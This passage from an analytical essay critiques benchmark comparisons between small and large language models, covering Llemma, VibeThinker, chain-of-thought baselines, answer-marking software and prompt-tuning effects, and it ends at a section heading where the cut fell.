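Llemma offers the comparison that Hsieh and colleagues left out, at a smaller scale. Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Llemma*, took Meta's Code Llama at 7 and 34 billion parameters and continued its pretraining on scientific papers, mathematical web pages and mathematical code. They ran the models before and after this training in the same software with the same prompts. (Code Llama is not a perfectly general model, since Meta had trained it on 500 billion tokens of code. On GSM8K and MATH the 7-billion version scores about the same as Llama 2, the general model behind it.)

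| Benchmark | Code Llama 7B | Llemma 7B | Code Llama 34B | Llemma 34B | Llemma 7B minus Code Llama 34B | Llemma 7B minus Llemma 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10.5 | 36.4 | 29.6 | 51.5 | +6.8 | −15.1 |
| MATH | 4.5 | 18.0 | 12.2 | 25.0 | +5.8 | −7.0 |
| University science problems | 4.4 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 11.8 | +0.7 | −4.1 |
| SAT mathematics | 9.4 | 53.1 | 40.6 | 71.9 | +12.5 | −18.8 |
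| Science questions from MMLU | 25.1 | 37.7 | 40.5 | 49.0 | −2.8 | −11.3 |
| GSM8K with Python | 27.1 | 40.1 | 52.7 | 62.6 | −12.6 | −22.5 |
| MATH with Python | 17.2 | 21.5 | 23.5 | 27.1 | −2.0 | −5.6 |

On four of the five benchmarks without Python, the specialised 7-billion-parameter model beats a general one almost five times its size. Once the large model gets the same kind of training, the small one loses on every row. The GSM8K lead splits like this:

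36.4 − 29.6 = (51.5 − 29.6) + (36.4 − 51.5) = 21.9 − 15.1

The first bracket is the large model's gain from mathematical training, and the second is how many points the small model loses by being small. Size was still worth 15 points, which the 6.8-point lead alone does not show, even though the larger Llemma had only a quarter of the extra training, 50 billion tokens against the smaller model's 200 billion.

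When the models can use Python, the smaller Llemma loses its lead over Code Llama 34B, which has no mathematical training but writes good enough programs to win by 12.6 points on GSM8K. Some of Llemma's gains without Python also have little to do with mathematics. Code Llama 7B scored 9.4% on the SAT questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, largely because it failed to finish with a valid answer. The test also has only 32 questions.

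Azerbayev and colleagues' abstract compares Llemma with Minerva at equal size. Both are specialised models, and the Minerva scores are Google's. Llemma 7B scores 20.2 points higher than the 8-billion-parameter Minerva on GSM8K and 3.9 points higher on MATH. The MATH comparison is more trustworthy because both teams used the same four worked examples. Google had not specified its GSM8K prompt, so Azerbayev and colleagues used eight examples from Wei and colleagues. Minerva's scores rise with size, from 14.1% on MATH at 8 billion parameters to 27.6% at 62 billion and 33.6% at 540 billion.

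### VibeThinker-1.5B

By 2025 developers were adding reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and making much bolder claims. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) described VibeThinker-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo. The developers started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and raised its score on AIME 2025 from 4.3% to 74.4%. DeepSeek R1, a 671-billion-parameter Chinese reasoning model, had scored 70.0%. VibeThinker-1.5B also scored higher than R1 on AIME 2024 (80.3% against 79.8%) and the 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament (50.4% against 41.7%), but much lower on GPQA Diamond (46.7% against 71.5%).

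The 70-point rise over the base model is the most convincing number here because the two models are the same size. The team puts the cost of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at 7,800 dollars, for about 3,900 hours on Nvidia H800 chips. This excludes what Alibaba spent on the base model.

VibeThinker-1.5B's lead in the same report depends heavily on whether its rivals use extended reasoning. On AIME 2025, VibeThinker scores 74.4, which is 5.2 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with extended reasoning (69.2) and 40.5 points ahead of the same model without it (33.9). Its lead over Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash likewise grows from 2.4 points to 27.8. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a reasoning model with non-reasoning ones may look uneven, but defend it because the rivals are so much larger and have had plenty of mathematical training. But the same large models did far better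 when they could reason at length, so the comparisons with non-reasoning models mostly measure the value of long reasoning.

### How Weibo trained the 3-billion-parameter model

In June 2026 Xu and colleagues followed up with VibeThinker-3B, built from another Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. They collected problems with reliable answers or tests and rewrote them into new problems. They then had stronger models solve each one several times and chose the answer by majority vote. They kept several correct solutions to the same problem so that the small model would learn more than one approach, and removed text that overlapped with the benchmarks. They trained the model on the whole collection, then on a hard subset containing solutions of at least 5,000 tokens to problems that VibeThinker-1.5B got wrong in at least six of eight attempts.

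Reinforcement learning came next, on mathematics, then code, then science. The method concentrates on problems that the model solves about half the time. If p is the share of correct attempts at a problem, that problem's weight is

w = exp(−γ × D), where D = p ln(p/0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.5)

and γ sets how strict the preference is. D is 0 when p is 0.5, about 0.37 when p is 0.9, and 0.69 when the model always succeeds or always fails. So hopeless problems and easy ones both count for less. A later stage moved some of the reward from long correct solutions to short correct ones. The team then trained the model on the best solutions from each stage, and finally on following instructions.

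The teacher models are a problem for any claim about size, because a good part of what the small model learned about solving contest problems came from larger models. Xu and colleagues describe the teachers only as strong and don't name them, so readers can't tell whether the small model outperformed any of its own teachers.

### What the scores compare

The team ran its own model 64 times on each question in most mathematics benchmarks, 16 times in IMO-AnswerBench (400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad) and GPQA Diamond, and 8 times in programming benchmarks. It averaged the results to get a steady estimate of Pass@1. It took the competing models' scores from their developers' reports, public leaderboards and official records.

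| Benchmark | VibeThinker-3B | with self-checking | DeepSeek V3.2 (671B) | GLM-5 (744B) | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 91.4 | 96.7 | 93.1 | 96.7 | 96.0 |
| AIME 2026 | 94.3 | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.8 | 91.7 |
| Harvard-MIT tournament 2025 | 89.3 | 95.4 | 90.2 | 97.9 | 97.5 |
| Brown University olympiad 2025 | 93.8 | 99.2 | 96.7 | – | 98.3 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 76.4 | 80.6 | 78.3 | 82.5 | 83.1 |
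| LiveCodeBench v6 | 80.2 | – | 80.8 | 85.5 | 87.4 |
| OJBench (contest programming) | 38.6 | – | 48.4 | 55.0 | 58.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 70.2 | 72.9 | 82.4 | 86.0 | 91.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 93.4 | – | 92.6 | 92.6 | – |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 74.5 | – | 60.7 | 76.5 | 70.4 |

The headline result was VibeThinker-3B's 94.3 on AIME 2026, against 94.2 for DeepSeek V3.2. With 30 questions and 64 attempts at each, a tenth of a point is about two answers out of 1,920. AIME 2026 is also the only one of the five mathematics benchmarks on which VibeThinker-3B beats either DeepSeek V3.2 or Gemini 3 Pro without extra help. Most of the strong models in the team's tables score between 90 and 96 on it, so the exam does little to distinguish them. On the harder IMO-AnswerBench, the models rank roughly as their sizes would suggest, though VibeThinker-3B is not far behind for a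 model with 3 billion parameters.

The scores are still remarkable. The other 3-billion-parameter model in the tables, Hugging Face's SmolLM3, gets 41.0 on AIME 2026, so training makes a difference of more than 50 points between models of the same size. The specialised model's instruction-following scores are also good, which suggests that a model this small can specialise without losing its general abilities.

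News coverage emphasised the difference in size. The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well* mentions rivals up to 333 times larger. The ratios are much smaller if we count only active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which VibeThinker-3B beats by 3.0 points on AIME 2026, has 132 times as many parameters in total but uses 17 billion per token, less than six times as many as VibeThinker-3B.

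### Self-checking for one side

The second column of scores comes from Xu and colleagues' Claim-Level Reliability Assessment. The model makes 32 attempts at a problem and extracts from each attempt five claims that its answer depends on. It then tries to prove or refute each claim. An attempt's reliability score is the share of its claims that survive, raised to the fifth power, so an attempt with all five intact scores 1, one with four scores 0.33 and one with three scores 0.08. The procedure picks the answer whose attempts have the highest total score. Three flawless attempts that agree on one answer would beat nine that agree on another but each have one bad claim, because 9 × 0.33 is just under 3.

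Self-checking adds 2.8 points on AIME 2026 and 6.1 on the Harvard-MIT tournament. Xu and colleagues applied it only to their own model. The large models in the table would very likely gain from it too, although those near 98 have little room to improve. Each answer also takes more than 32 times as much computing, which reduces any saving from the model's size. Comparing the self-checked row with other models' single attempts gives one side the advantage of a vote, much like letting only one side use Python.

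### Fresh programming contests

The most persuasive test in the VibeThinker-3B report uses problems that appeared only weeks before it. In eight LeetCode contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026, 123 of the model's 128 submissions passed (96.1%). GPT-5.3-Codex passed all 128, Gemini 3 Flash passed 124, GPT-5.2 passed 122, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 111 and GLM-5 passed 98.

Each contest has four problems, with four attempts at each, so the 128 submissions cover 32 distinct problems. Four of VibeThinker's five failures came in a single contest, where seven other models also scored exactly 12 out of 16, most likely because all of them failed the same hard problem every time. Treating the attempts as 128 independent trials therefore makes the comparison look more precise than it is, and the one-submission gap between VibeThinker-3B and GPT-5.2 is not evidence that either is better. The rivals'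 results apparently come from LeetCode's public leaderboard, since the team left out one contest because the leaderboard had no data for it. Every submission was in Python.

In June 2026, gmays posted a VentureBeat story, *Why Weibo's tiny VibeThinker-3B has the AI world arguing over benchmarks again*, to Hacker News, where a commenter said the result was simply overfitting, meaning that the training had followed the benchmarks too closely to teach anything general. The contest results count against the crudest form of this criticism, because a model that had only memorised old test problems could hardly have 96% of its submissions to new contests accepted. The model may still be overfitted in a looser sense, because LeetCode problems follow familiar patterns and there are thousands of older ones to learn from. In another Hacker News thread, timhigins's *VibeThinker*, a commenter warned that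 the model would do worse in languages other than Python. On the model card, Xu and colleagues recommend it for LeetCode-type problems and say that they did not train it to call tools.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, gives a more careful reading in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*. He finds the scores impressive and the training recipe sensible. But he objects that the competing models' scores do not all come from the same test set-up, and he would keep the self-checked results separate from the ordinary ones. He also notes that the team reports neither the total cost nor a full set of experiments that remove one training stage at a time. Without those experiments, it is unclear how much of the result comes from the unusual reinforcement learning and how much from good solutions by strong teacher models.

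### Does reasoning compress?

Xu and colleagues generalise from their scores to what they call the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They argue that mathematics and programming rely on a limited set of procedures (search, checking constraints, correcting errors and combining steps), which a small model can hold if it gets the right training. They argue that knowledge of the world consists of many separate facts, which take many parameters to store. They don't claim that a 3-billion-parameter model can replace a large general one.

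Their tables give the idea some support. VibeThinker-3B is within three points of DeepSeek V3.2 on all five mathematics benchmarks, but on GPQA Diamond it trails DeepSeek V3.2 by 12.2 points and Gemini 3 Pro by 21.7. The self-checking results also fit, since repeated attempts can correct occasional mistakes but are not much use if the model never learned the fact. The procedure recovered 5.3 of the 8.6 points the model was missing on AIME 2025, but only 2.7 of 29.8 on GPQA Diamond.

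Other results in the same tables don't fit this explanation well. OJBench, which uses programming contest problems, clearly tests reasoning with checkable answers, yet the model trails GLM-5 on it by 16.4 points, slightly more than on GPQA Diamond (15.8). Some other small models also score higher on GPQA Diamond's science questions. Qwen3.5-4B, with 4 billion parameters, scores 76.2, and Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, with 14 billion, scores 81.9, about the same as DeepSeek V3.2. The shortfall may come as much from Weibo's choice of training data as from a limit on what 3 billion parameters can store.

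Comparing Weibo's own two models can't test the hypothesis, because they differ in both base model and training. Comparing OpenAI's two gpt-oss models comes closer to testing it, and Weibo's tables include both at high reasoning effort.

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 91.7 | 92.5 | 0.8 |
| AIME 2026 | 90.2 | 93.2 | 3.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5 | 80.1 | 8.6 |
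| Harvard-MIT tournament 2025 | 76.7 | 90.0 | 13.3 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 61.9 | 75.6 | 13.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 61.0 | 81.9 | 20.9 |

The larger model's advantage is bigger on the harder mathematics and on programming than on GPQA Diamond, which weakens the impression from AIME and GPQA Diamond alone that reasoning compresses into a small model and knowledge does not. The AIME gaps seem small because both models are near full marks. These are again quoted scores, and the programming row is shaky because, according to Weibo's 2025 report, "LiveCodeBench v6" can mean either a set of 131 problems or a set of 454 that usually gives higher scores. Even so, the scores suggest a narrower version of the hypothesis, that a 3-billion-parameter model can hold enough reasoning for AIME-level mathematics. It is still open what extra size would add on harder problems, and training a larger base model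 with Weibo's recipe would help to settle that.

### Old baselines

A trained small model looks even better when its rivals are out of date. In *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (Amazon Web Services, December 2025), Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350M, a 350-million-parameter model that Meta released in 2022. They used 187,542 examples from ToolBench, a benchmark on which models must call outside software to carry out a request. They reported a pass rate of 77.55%, compared with 26.00% for ChatGPT, 2.73% for Claude and 30.18% for the 7-billion-parameter ToolLLaMA.

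The comparison models are the ones ToolBench's developers used in 2023. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and others were training models specifically to call tools, but the table includes none of these. It also omits GPT-4, although Jhandi and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that ToolBench's developers had compared their own models with it. The result therefore provides almost no evidence of how a 350-million-parameter model would perform against a large model from the same period.

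The comparison also mixes methods. ToolLLaMA scored 16.27% when it followed one line of reasoning and 30.18% when a search let it back up and try another path, while ChatGPT and Claude appear only with the single line of reasoning. Jhandi and colleagues argue that the large models' extra parameters hurt their performance on this task, but Claude's score of below 3% looks more like a failure to use the expected format.

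The comparison with ToolLLaMA is stranger. ToolLLaMA also trained on ToolBench data and has 20 times as many parameters, so it is hard to see why a smaller model with an older base should more than double its score after one pass through similar data. The marking may explain the gap. ChatGPT judged whether each written sequence of calls would have solved the task, and nobody had to run the calls. A model just trained on 187,542 examples in the benchmark's own format would be good at writing sequences that look right. Jhandi and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity between their training data and the test raises doubts about how the model would do with unfamiliar tools.

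Weibo's reports show that a baseline can become outdated within months, even when its name and size stay the same. VibeThinker-1.5B, which Weibo published in November 2025, beat the January 2025 version of DeepSeek R1 by 4.4 points on AIME 2025. DeepSeek had already updated R1 in May, and Weibo's later tables for VibeThinker-3B put the updated version at 87.5, which is 13.1 points above VibeThinker-1.5B. On the Harvard-MIT tournament, VibeThinker-1.5B beat the January version by 8.7 points but trailed the May version by 29.

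## Experiments that vary the prompt and the worked examples

Developers' reports usually compare models that differ in design, training and prompt all at once. A cheaper experiment keeps the models fixed and changes only the text they receive. A new prompt can widen the gap between a small and a large model by 30 points, close it or reverse it, sometimes only because it changes whether the marking software can read the replies.

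### Direct answers that contain reasoning

To measure what chain of thought adds, researchers subtract a model's score when it answers directly from its score when it reasons in writing. This only works if the model doesn't also write out its reasoning when it is meant to answer directly. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them nothing stopped the model from doing so. They then measured how often 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters reason in writing when they are meant to answer directly.

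Each model answered every question in three ways. One prompt told it to think step by step. Another, the requested baseline, asked for only the final answer, without working. The forced baseline made the same request, but the researchers began the model's reply with `\boxed{`, the LaTeX command that puts a box around a result. They then cut the model off after 16 more tokens, which is enough for a number but hardly for a calculation. They ran all three under 24 templates drawn at random from a bank of wordings and layouts, on GSM8K, the MATH-500 problems with numerical answers and 25 BIG-Bench Hard tasks.

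Many models did not follow the request. On average, 43% of answers to such requests on GSM8K and MATH-500 were longer than 16 tokens, as were 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K the rate for individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. Even when the prompt forbade any working "under any circumstances", a third of the replies were long. Length is only a rough sign of reasoning, since some long replies just restated the question. A judge model found a real reasoning step in about two thirds of the long answers in mathematics and 44% of those on BIG-Bench Hard. It almost never found one in a short answer.

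When models asked for a direct answer replied at length instead, the extra words improved their accuracy. On the MATH-500 questions where this happened, they got 38.0% right, compared with 17.7% when forced to answer immediately and 46.9% with chain of thought. Chain of thought therefore appears to add little for a model that already reasons in its "direct" answers. Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship, was the most accurate model in the study on both mathematics benchmarks, even with its reasoning mode switched off. On MATH-500, its accuracy with chain of thought was 2.7 points higher than when it was asked to answer directly and 16.0 points higher than when it was forced to.

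The choice of baseline also affects which models gain more from chain of thought. Ariel and colleagues compared the gains for every pair of models. Switching between the two baselines reversed which model gained more in 18% to 21% of pairs across the three benchmarks, while switching to another template did so in only 4% to 8%.

Several well-known papers report that chain of thought helps large models most, which would make it a poor prompt for testing small ones. Ariel and colleagues checked this in eight series of models, each from one developer in several sizes. On MATH-500, the gain over a requested direct answer rose with size in seven series, but the gain over a forced direct answer rose in only four. On BIG-Bench Hard, the gain rose with size in six series against the requested answer and in all eight against the forced one. The claim mostly holds for puzzles in logic and language,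 but for competition mathematics it depends on how the researcher obtained the direct answer.

### A correction, and where it fails

Ariel and colleagues found a simple way to convert one kind of gain into the other. Let C be a model's accuracy with chain of thought, F its accuracy when forced, and w the share of its requested answers that run past 16 tokens. Suppose that the long requested answers score like chain of thought and the short ones like forced answers. Requested accuracy is then wC + (1 − w)F, and the gain over it is

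C − [wC + (1 − w)F] = (1 − w)(C − F)

which is the forced gain times one minus the share of long answers. Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of the MATH-500 questions, so its corrected gain is about 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 that the researchers measured. Counting long answers needs no answer key, and 50 questions are enough for a good estimate.

The correction cut the number of pairs in the wrong order from 84 to 24 out of 406 on MATH-500, and from 83 to 48 on GSM8K. If a team could use chain of thought for only a third of its models and asked the rest for the answer alone, choosing that third by forced gains would lose 13.2 points per chosen model on MATH-500 compared with the best possible choice. Choosing by corrected gains would lose 0.8 points.

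The correction failed on HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. Its answers are often long names, so a reply of more than 16 tokens usually contains no reasoning, and chain of thought adds so little (0.7 points for the median model) that tiny differences reorder the models. The correction also failed on BIG-Bench Hard under strict marking, which accepts only answers in the required box. Short replies often left out the box, and w doesn't measure that. When the software accepted correct answers in other formats, the correction cut the number of wrongly ordered pairs from 85 to 47.

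Neither baseline is a neutral measure of ability. Rewording the sentence that asks for the final answer reversed 13% of GSM8K pairs under the requested baseline and only 1% under the forced one, so the forced baseline looks more stable. But starting a model's reply for it can change what the model does. When asked for the answer alone, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B hardly ever wrote out its working, yet it scored 36.2% on MATH-500 by request and 50.7% when forced.

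### One size gap under three prompts

Ariel and colleagues repeated the experiment with six larger models. Their accuracy tables can be used to compare models of very different sizes under each prompt, though they don't make this comparison. These are GSM8K scores for four of the six. Lenient marking accepts a correct answer in the wrong format, and it also applies to the last two columns.

| Model | Parameters | Answer requested, strict marking | Answer requested, lenient marking | Answer forced | Chain of thought |
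|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 8.9 billion | 23.7 | 24.0 | 24.3 | 94.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 54.1 | 56.4 | 34.5 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 125 billion (10 active) | 11.4 | 40.2 | 51.2 | 97.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion (41 active) | 55.7 | 56.5 | 56.2 | 96.8 |

With lenient marking, Ministral trails Llama by 32.4 points when the prompt asks for the answer alone, by 10.2 when the answer is forced and by 0.7 with chain of thought. The 32.4-point gap is between a model that often reasoned and one that almost never did, since Llama wrote long replies to 41% of the questions and Ministral to fewer than 1%. The 0.7-point gap is small partly because both models are close to full marks.

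Ministral and Mistral Large 3 make a cleaner comparison because they come from the same developer and release, and neither reasoned unprompted on GSM8K. The gap between them on GSM8K is 31.9 points when they must answer directly and 2.4 with chain of thought. On the harder MATH-500, it shrinks from 21.8 to 8.9. Writing out the steps seems to make up for much of what a small model can't do without them. Reporting only chain-of-thought scores would therefore make size look much less important than reporting only direct-answer scores.

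### How the marking can pick the winner

A small-model win in the strict column is due entirely to answer format. When asked for the answer alone, Qwen3.5-122B scored 12.3 points below Ministral, which has a fourteenth as many parameters. The Qwen model was told to box its answer, but 31,129 of its 38,251 replies gave the bare answer without a box, which strict marking can't parse. With lenient marking, the Qwen model leads by 16.2 points.

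Competition mathematics has a similar problem, because one number can be written in many ways in LaTeX. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, graded MATH-500 answers with two programs. The standard grader gave the instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters 78.0% and the one with 8 billion 73.4%. The other program, Math-Verify, gave them 79.0% and 83.0%, which turned the smaller model's 4.6-point lead into a 4.0-point deficit. Math-Verify also makes mistakes. In one case it rejected `\dfrac{1}{4}` because the answer key had `\frac{1}{4}`, the same fraction in a different type size. Both programs rejected "C" where the key had "(C)".

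Some common test software for GSM8K takes the last number in a reply as the answer. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that this under-scored zero-shot answers, because their prompt told models to put the result in a box, and the last number in the text was often different. Suppose a model boxes the correct answer to the bagel problem, 8, and then adds that Olivia started with 23 dollars. The software reads 23 and marks the answer wrong. When Cheng and colleagues made the software read the box instead, zero-shot scores rose from below the few-shot scores to above them. Much of the apparent benefit of worked examples had come from their closing phrase, "So the answer is", which taught models to end with their answer.

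Srivastava and colleagues argued that rigid marking hurts small models most. These cases suggest more broadly that it hurts whichever model's usual output differs from what the marking software accepts, which in the Qwen3.5 case was the larger model.

### What worked examples teach

In 2022, worked examples made a large difference, and researchers tested which parts of them mattered. In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) changed one element of the examples at a time and gave each version to a 62-billion-parameter PaLM.

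| Worked examples in the prompt | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 10.1 |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 27.4 |
| Greek letters in place of numbers | 25.7 |
| Wrong equations, such as 5 + 3 = 7 | 24.4 |
| Sentences without equations | 21.5 |
| Equations without sentences | 10.0 |

Wrong arithmetic in the examples lowered PaLM's score by only 3 points, so the model can't have been learning arithmetic from them. Removing the sentences eliminated the whole gain. The examples apparently showed PaLM what a worked solution looks like, with words that tie each number to something in the question. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh report that GPT-3 and Codex behaved similarly, which fits the drop Gao and colleagues saw when they gave Codex programs with meaningless variable names. But errors in the examples mattered much more on a test of whether sentences about sport are plausible, where false statements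 cut PaLM's score from 93.7% to 46.0%, slightly worse than guessing.

By 2025 most models had been trained on so many worked solutions that adding a few more to the prompt didn't help. Cheng and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on the full GSM8K and MATH test sets with the corrected marking. For the stronger models, eight examples gave about the same accuracy as none, or less, whichever of several methods the researchers used to choose them. Examples with solutions written by DeepSeek R1 or the large Qwen2.5-Max worked a little better than ordinary ones but rarely beat a prompt with none. When the researchers replaced half the words in the examples with "XXX", Qwen2.5-72B did about as well as before.

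Examples considerably improved the results of Llama 3.2 1B and of two older 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and the first Qwen. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is newer and smaller than those two, did best without examples. How much a model needs examples seems to depend more on its training than on its size. Using a few-shot prompt for both models in a comparison therefore helps an old or weak model but does little for a recent one, which matters when a new small model is compared with an old large one.

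Examples that show only answers can lower accuracy. Ariel and colleagues put five solved questions with bare answers before the GSM8K question. Accuracy fell by 5.7 points measured against the requested baseline and rose by 2.9 against the forced one. The models copied the style of the examples and stopped reasoning, and the share of long replies fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. On BIG-Bench Hard, the same kind of prompt raised requested scores by 21.7 points under strict marking but only 1.4 under lenient marking, because nearly all of the strict gain came from the models learning to put their answers in the box.

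### Base models against tuned ones

Munjal and colleagues tested whether instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, improves reasoning. They compared eight tuned models with their base models and reported that the base models scored up to 32.7 points higher on GSM8K when the prompt had no examples. The scores below are Pass@20, which counts a question as solved if any of 20 attempts is correct.

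| Model | Base, zero-shot | Tuned, zero-shot | Base, 8 examples | Tuned, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| Llama3-3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7 | 67.9 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| Kimi-K2 (1 trillion) | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

Base models score higher than tuned models in seven of the eight zero-shot comparisons. With eight examples, each type scores higher in four, and no pair in the table differs by more than 7.4 points. Munjal and colleagues conclude that tuned models rely on particular prompts and may not have gained any deeper ability to reason.

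The tuned models' zero-shot scores are hard to accept as a measure of reasoning. Without examples, a 0.6-billion-parameter model beats Kimi-K2 by 17 points, but with examples it loses by 10. Ariel and colleagues got 95% from the closely related Llama 3.1 70B with a zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt and a single greedy answer, far above the 58.2% that Munjal and colleagues report for 20 attempts. The output format is a likely cause. The tuned models had to return their reasoning and answer in JSON, a strict data format, while the base models wrote ordinary text from which a small language model extracted the answer. If the tuned models often got the format wrong, the examples may have helped mainly by showing them the format.

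Decoding also differed. For the base models, Munjal and colleagues started each of the 20 attempts with a different first token and then decoded greedily. For the tuned models, they sampled 20 times at a temperature of 0.05, so low that the attempts must have been nearly identical. Varied attempts raise the score when one correct answer in 20 is enough. They left identical sampling for both groups to future work. Until someone does that, the table is better evidence about prompts and formats than about instruction tuning.

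### Does asking for brevity reverse small-model wins?

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) argues that large models lose to small ones on some questions because the large ones write too much. Hakim ran 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks, including GSM8K, and picked out the 115 problems on which models of up to 10 billion parameters beat those of 70 billion or more. Three small and four large models then answered these problems under the original prompt, one asking for a brief reply (under 50 words for GSM8K), and one asking for only the answer.

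| Prompt | Small models | Large models | Small models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4 | 40.2 | 44.2 |
| Brief | 81.3 | 66.5 | 14.8 |
| Answer only | 69.5 | 61.7 | 7.8 |

The brief prompt put the large models ahead on two of the benchmarks. They went from 13.1 points behind to 7.7 points ahead on GSM8K, and from 27.3 points behind to 15.9 points ahead on science questions from MMLU. Hakim takes this as proof that large models have superior abilities that standard prompts hide.

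The trouble is how Hakim chose the problems. Some of the small models' wins must have been luck, cases where a large model slipped on a question it would usually get right. Many of those slips would disappear under almost any other prompt, and the large models would seem to improve. A control run should reveal this regression to the mean by showing how far the gap shrinks on its own. Hakim's control can't do that because it used the same prompt as the selection. Its runs were apparently new, since the count of 2,415 evaluations includes them, but greedy decoding gives nearly the same answer every time. The slips therefore stayed in the control, and only the other two prompts could remove them.

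Data from Cheng and colleagues give a rough idea of the size of this effect. Llama 3.1 8B got 183 GSM8K questions wrong with no examples and 182 wrong with eight, so its score hardly changed. But only 91 of the errors were the same. The new prompt corrected 92 of 183 wrong answers, about 50%, and spoiled 91 of 1,136 right ones, about 8%. If Hakim's large models, which were wrong on 59.8% of the chosen problems, changed their answers at those rates, their gain would be

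59.8 × 0.50 − 40.2 × 0.08 ≈ 27 points

and Hakim measured 26.3. For the small models the same sum predicts a gain of about 1 point, and they lost 3.1. So a change of prompt that makes a model no better overall could produce nearly everything in the brief row. The close match is partly a coincidence, since the rates come from one 8-billion-parameter model on one benchmark. Still, regression to the mean could plausibly explain most of the improvement. It could explain the reversals too, because large models are normally better at GSM8K and would move ahead again once the luck wore off. Those reversals rest on 13 problems from GSM8K and 11 from MMLU.

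The selection was also unusually sensitive to chance. Hakim's list includes only four models with 70 billion parameters or more, all versions of Llama, so a mistake by one of them lowers the group's score on that problem by 25 points.

The brief prompts changed the answer format as well as the length. On multiple-choice questions, the original prompt gave the question followed by "Answer:", and the software searched the reply for a letter and marked it wrong if it found none. Replies were limited to 512 tokens. The brief prompt told models to give "just the letter" and one sentence of explanation. A model that rambled without naming a letter, or reached the limit first, would fail under the original prompt but could pass under the brief one without reasoning any better. The answer-only prompt raised the large models' score by 21.5 points while leaving no room for reasoning, as one would expect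 if format or luck explained much of the improvement.

Brevity may still help large models somewhat. Testing this would require either a brief prompt on all 1,485 problems or a control prompt that rewords the original without asking for brevity. Even if the 26-point gain on 7.7% of the problems is real, it adds about 2 points on the whole set, and that could disappear if brevity made the large models less accurate on the rest.

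### The same prompt for every model, or the best prompt for each

Researchers have two standards for a fair comparison, and each one can make the other's results look biased.

One kind of experiment gives every model the same prompt. This is simple to check, and nobody can favour their own model by working harder on its prompt. But a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which seemingly harmless changes of format moved models by up to eight places on a leaderboard, and the best template for one model did not carry over to others, even in the same family. A shared prompt can also favour models of one size. Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026) tested text classification in *TextReasoningBench* and found that simple chain of thought typically added 1% to 3% for big models, while elaborate methods that explore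 many lines of reasoning could lower scores, especially for small models.

The other standard is to find the best prompt for each model, which is closer to what a company would do before deploying one. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) reports that prompts tuned for each model raised scores by 6% on average and changed the rankings on five of seven benchmarks. In *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026), tuning the prompts changed which model came first on GSM8K, and the new rankings agreed only weakly with the old ones. However, tuning sometimes lowered a score, and for one model on MMLU the method found no better prompt. A ranking by best prompts therefore partly measures how well the tuning method works on each model.

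A fair comparison also depends on putting the same effort into each model's prompt, which readers usually can't check. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines this for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search. Giving one model its best prompt while the others kept their defaults was enough to change the rankings. A developer who reports whichever prompt worked best during development does this unintentionally. Similarly, when Codex was compared with PaLM, Codex got a new Python prompt built on PaLM's example problems, while PaLM kept its old prompt.

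For choosing a model to use, it makes more sense to compare each model under its best prompt, provided that every model gets the same tuning budget and the tuning uses questions from outside the test. For a claim about size, I would start by giving every model the same prompt in many wordings, as Ariel and colleagues did with their templates. But even averaged over every template, their two baselines agreed on the order of only 80% of model pairs on GSM8K, because rewording doesn't settle whether a model may reason before it answers. Ariel and colleagues recommend testing models with the kind of request they will get in use, and reporting how often the "direct" answers were long.

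## Experiments that vary sampling, search and computing cost

Given the same prompt, one model may answer once while another writes 256 solutions for a verifier to choose from, which takes far more computation. Since 2024, several groups have used extra attempts to make small models outperform much larger ones. These experiments are usually better controlled than developers' reports because one team runs most of the models. Their weakness is that the reported computation often includes the small model but not the verifier.

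### How sampling and search work

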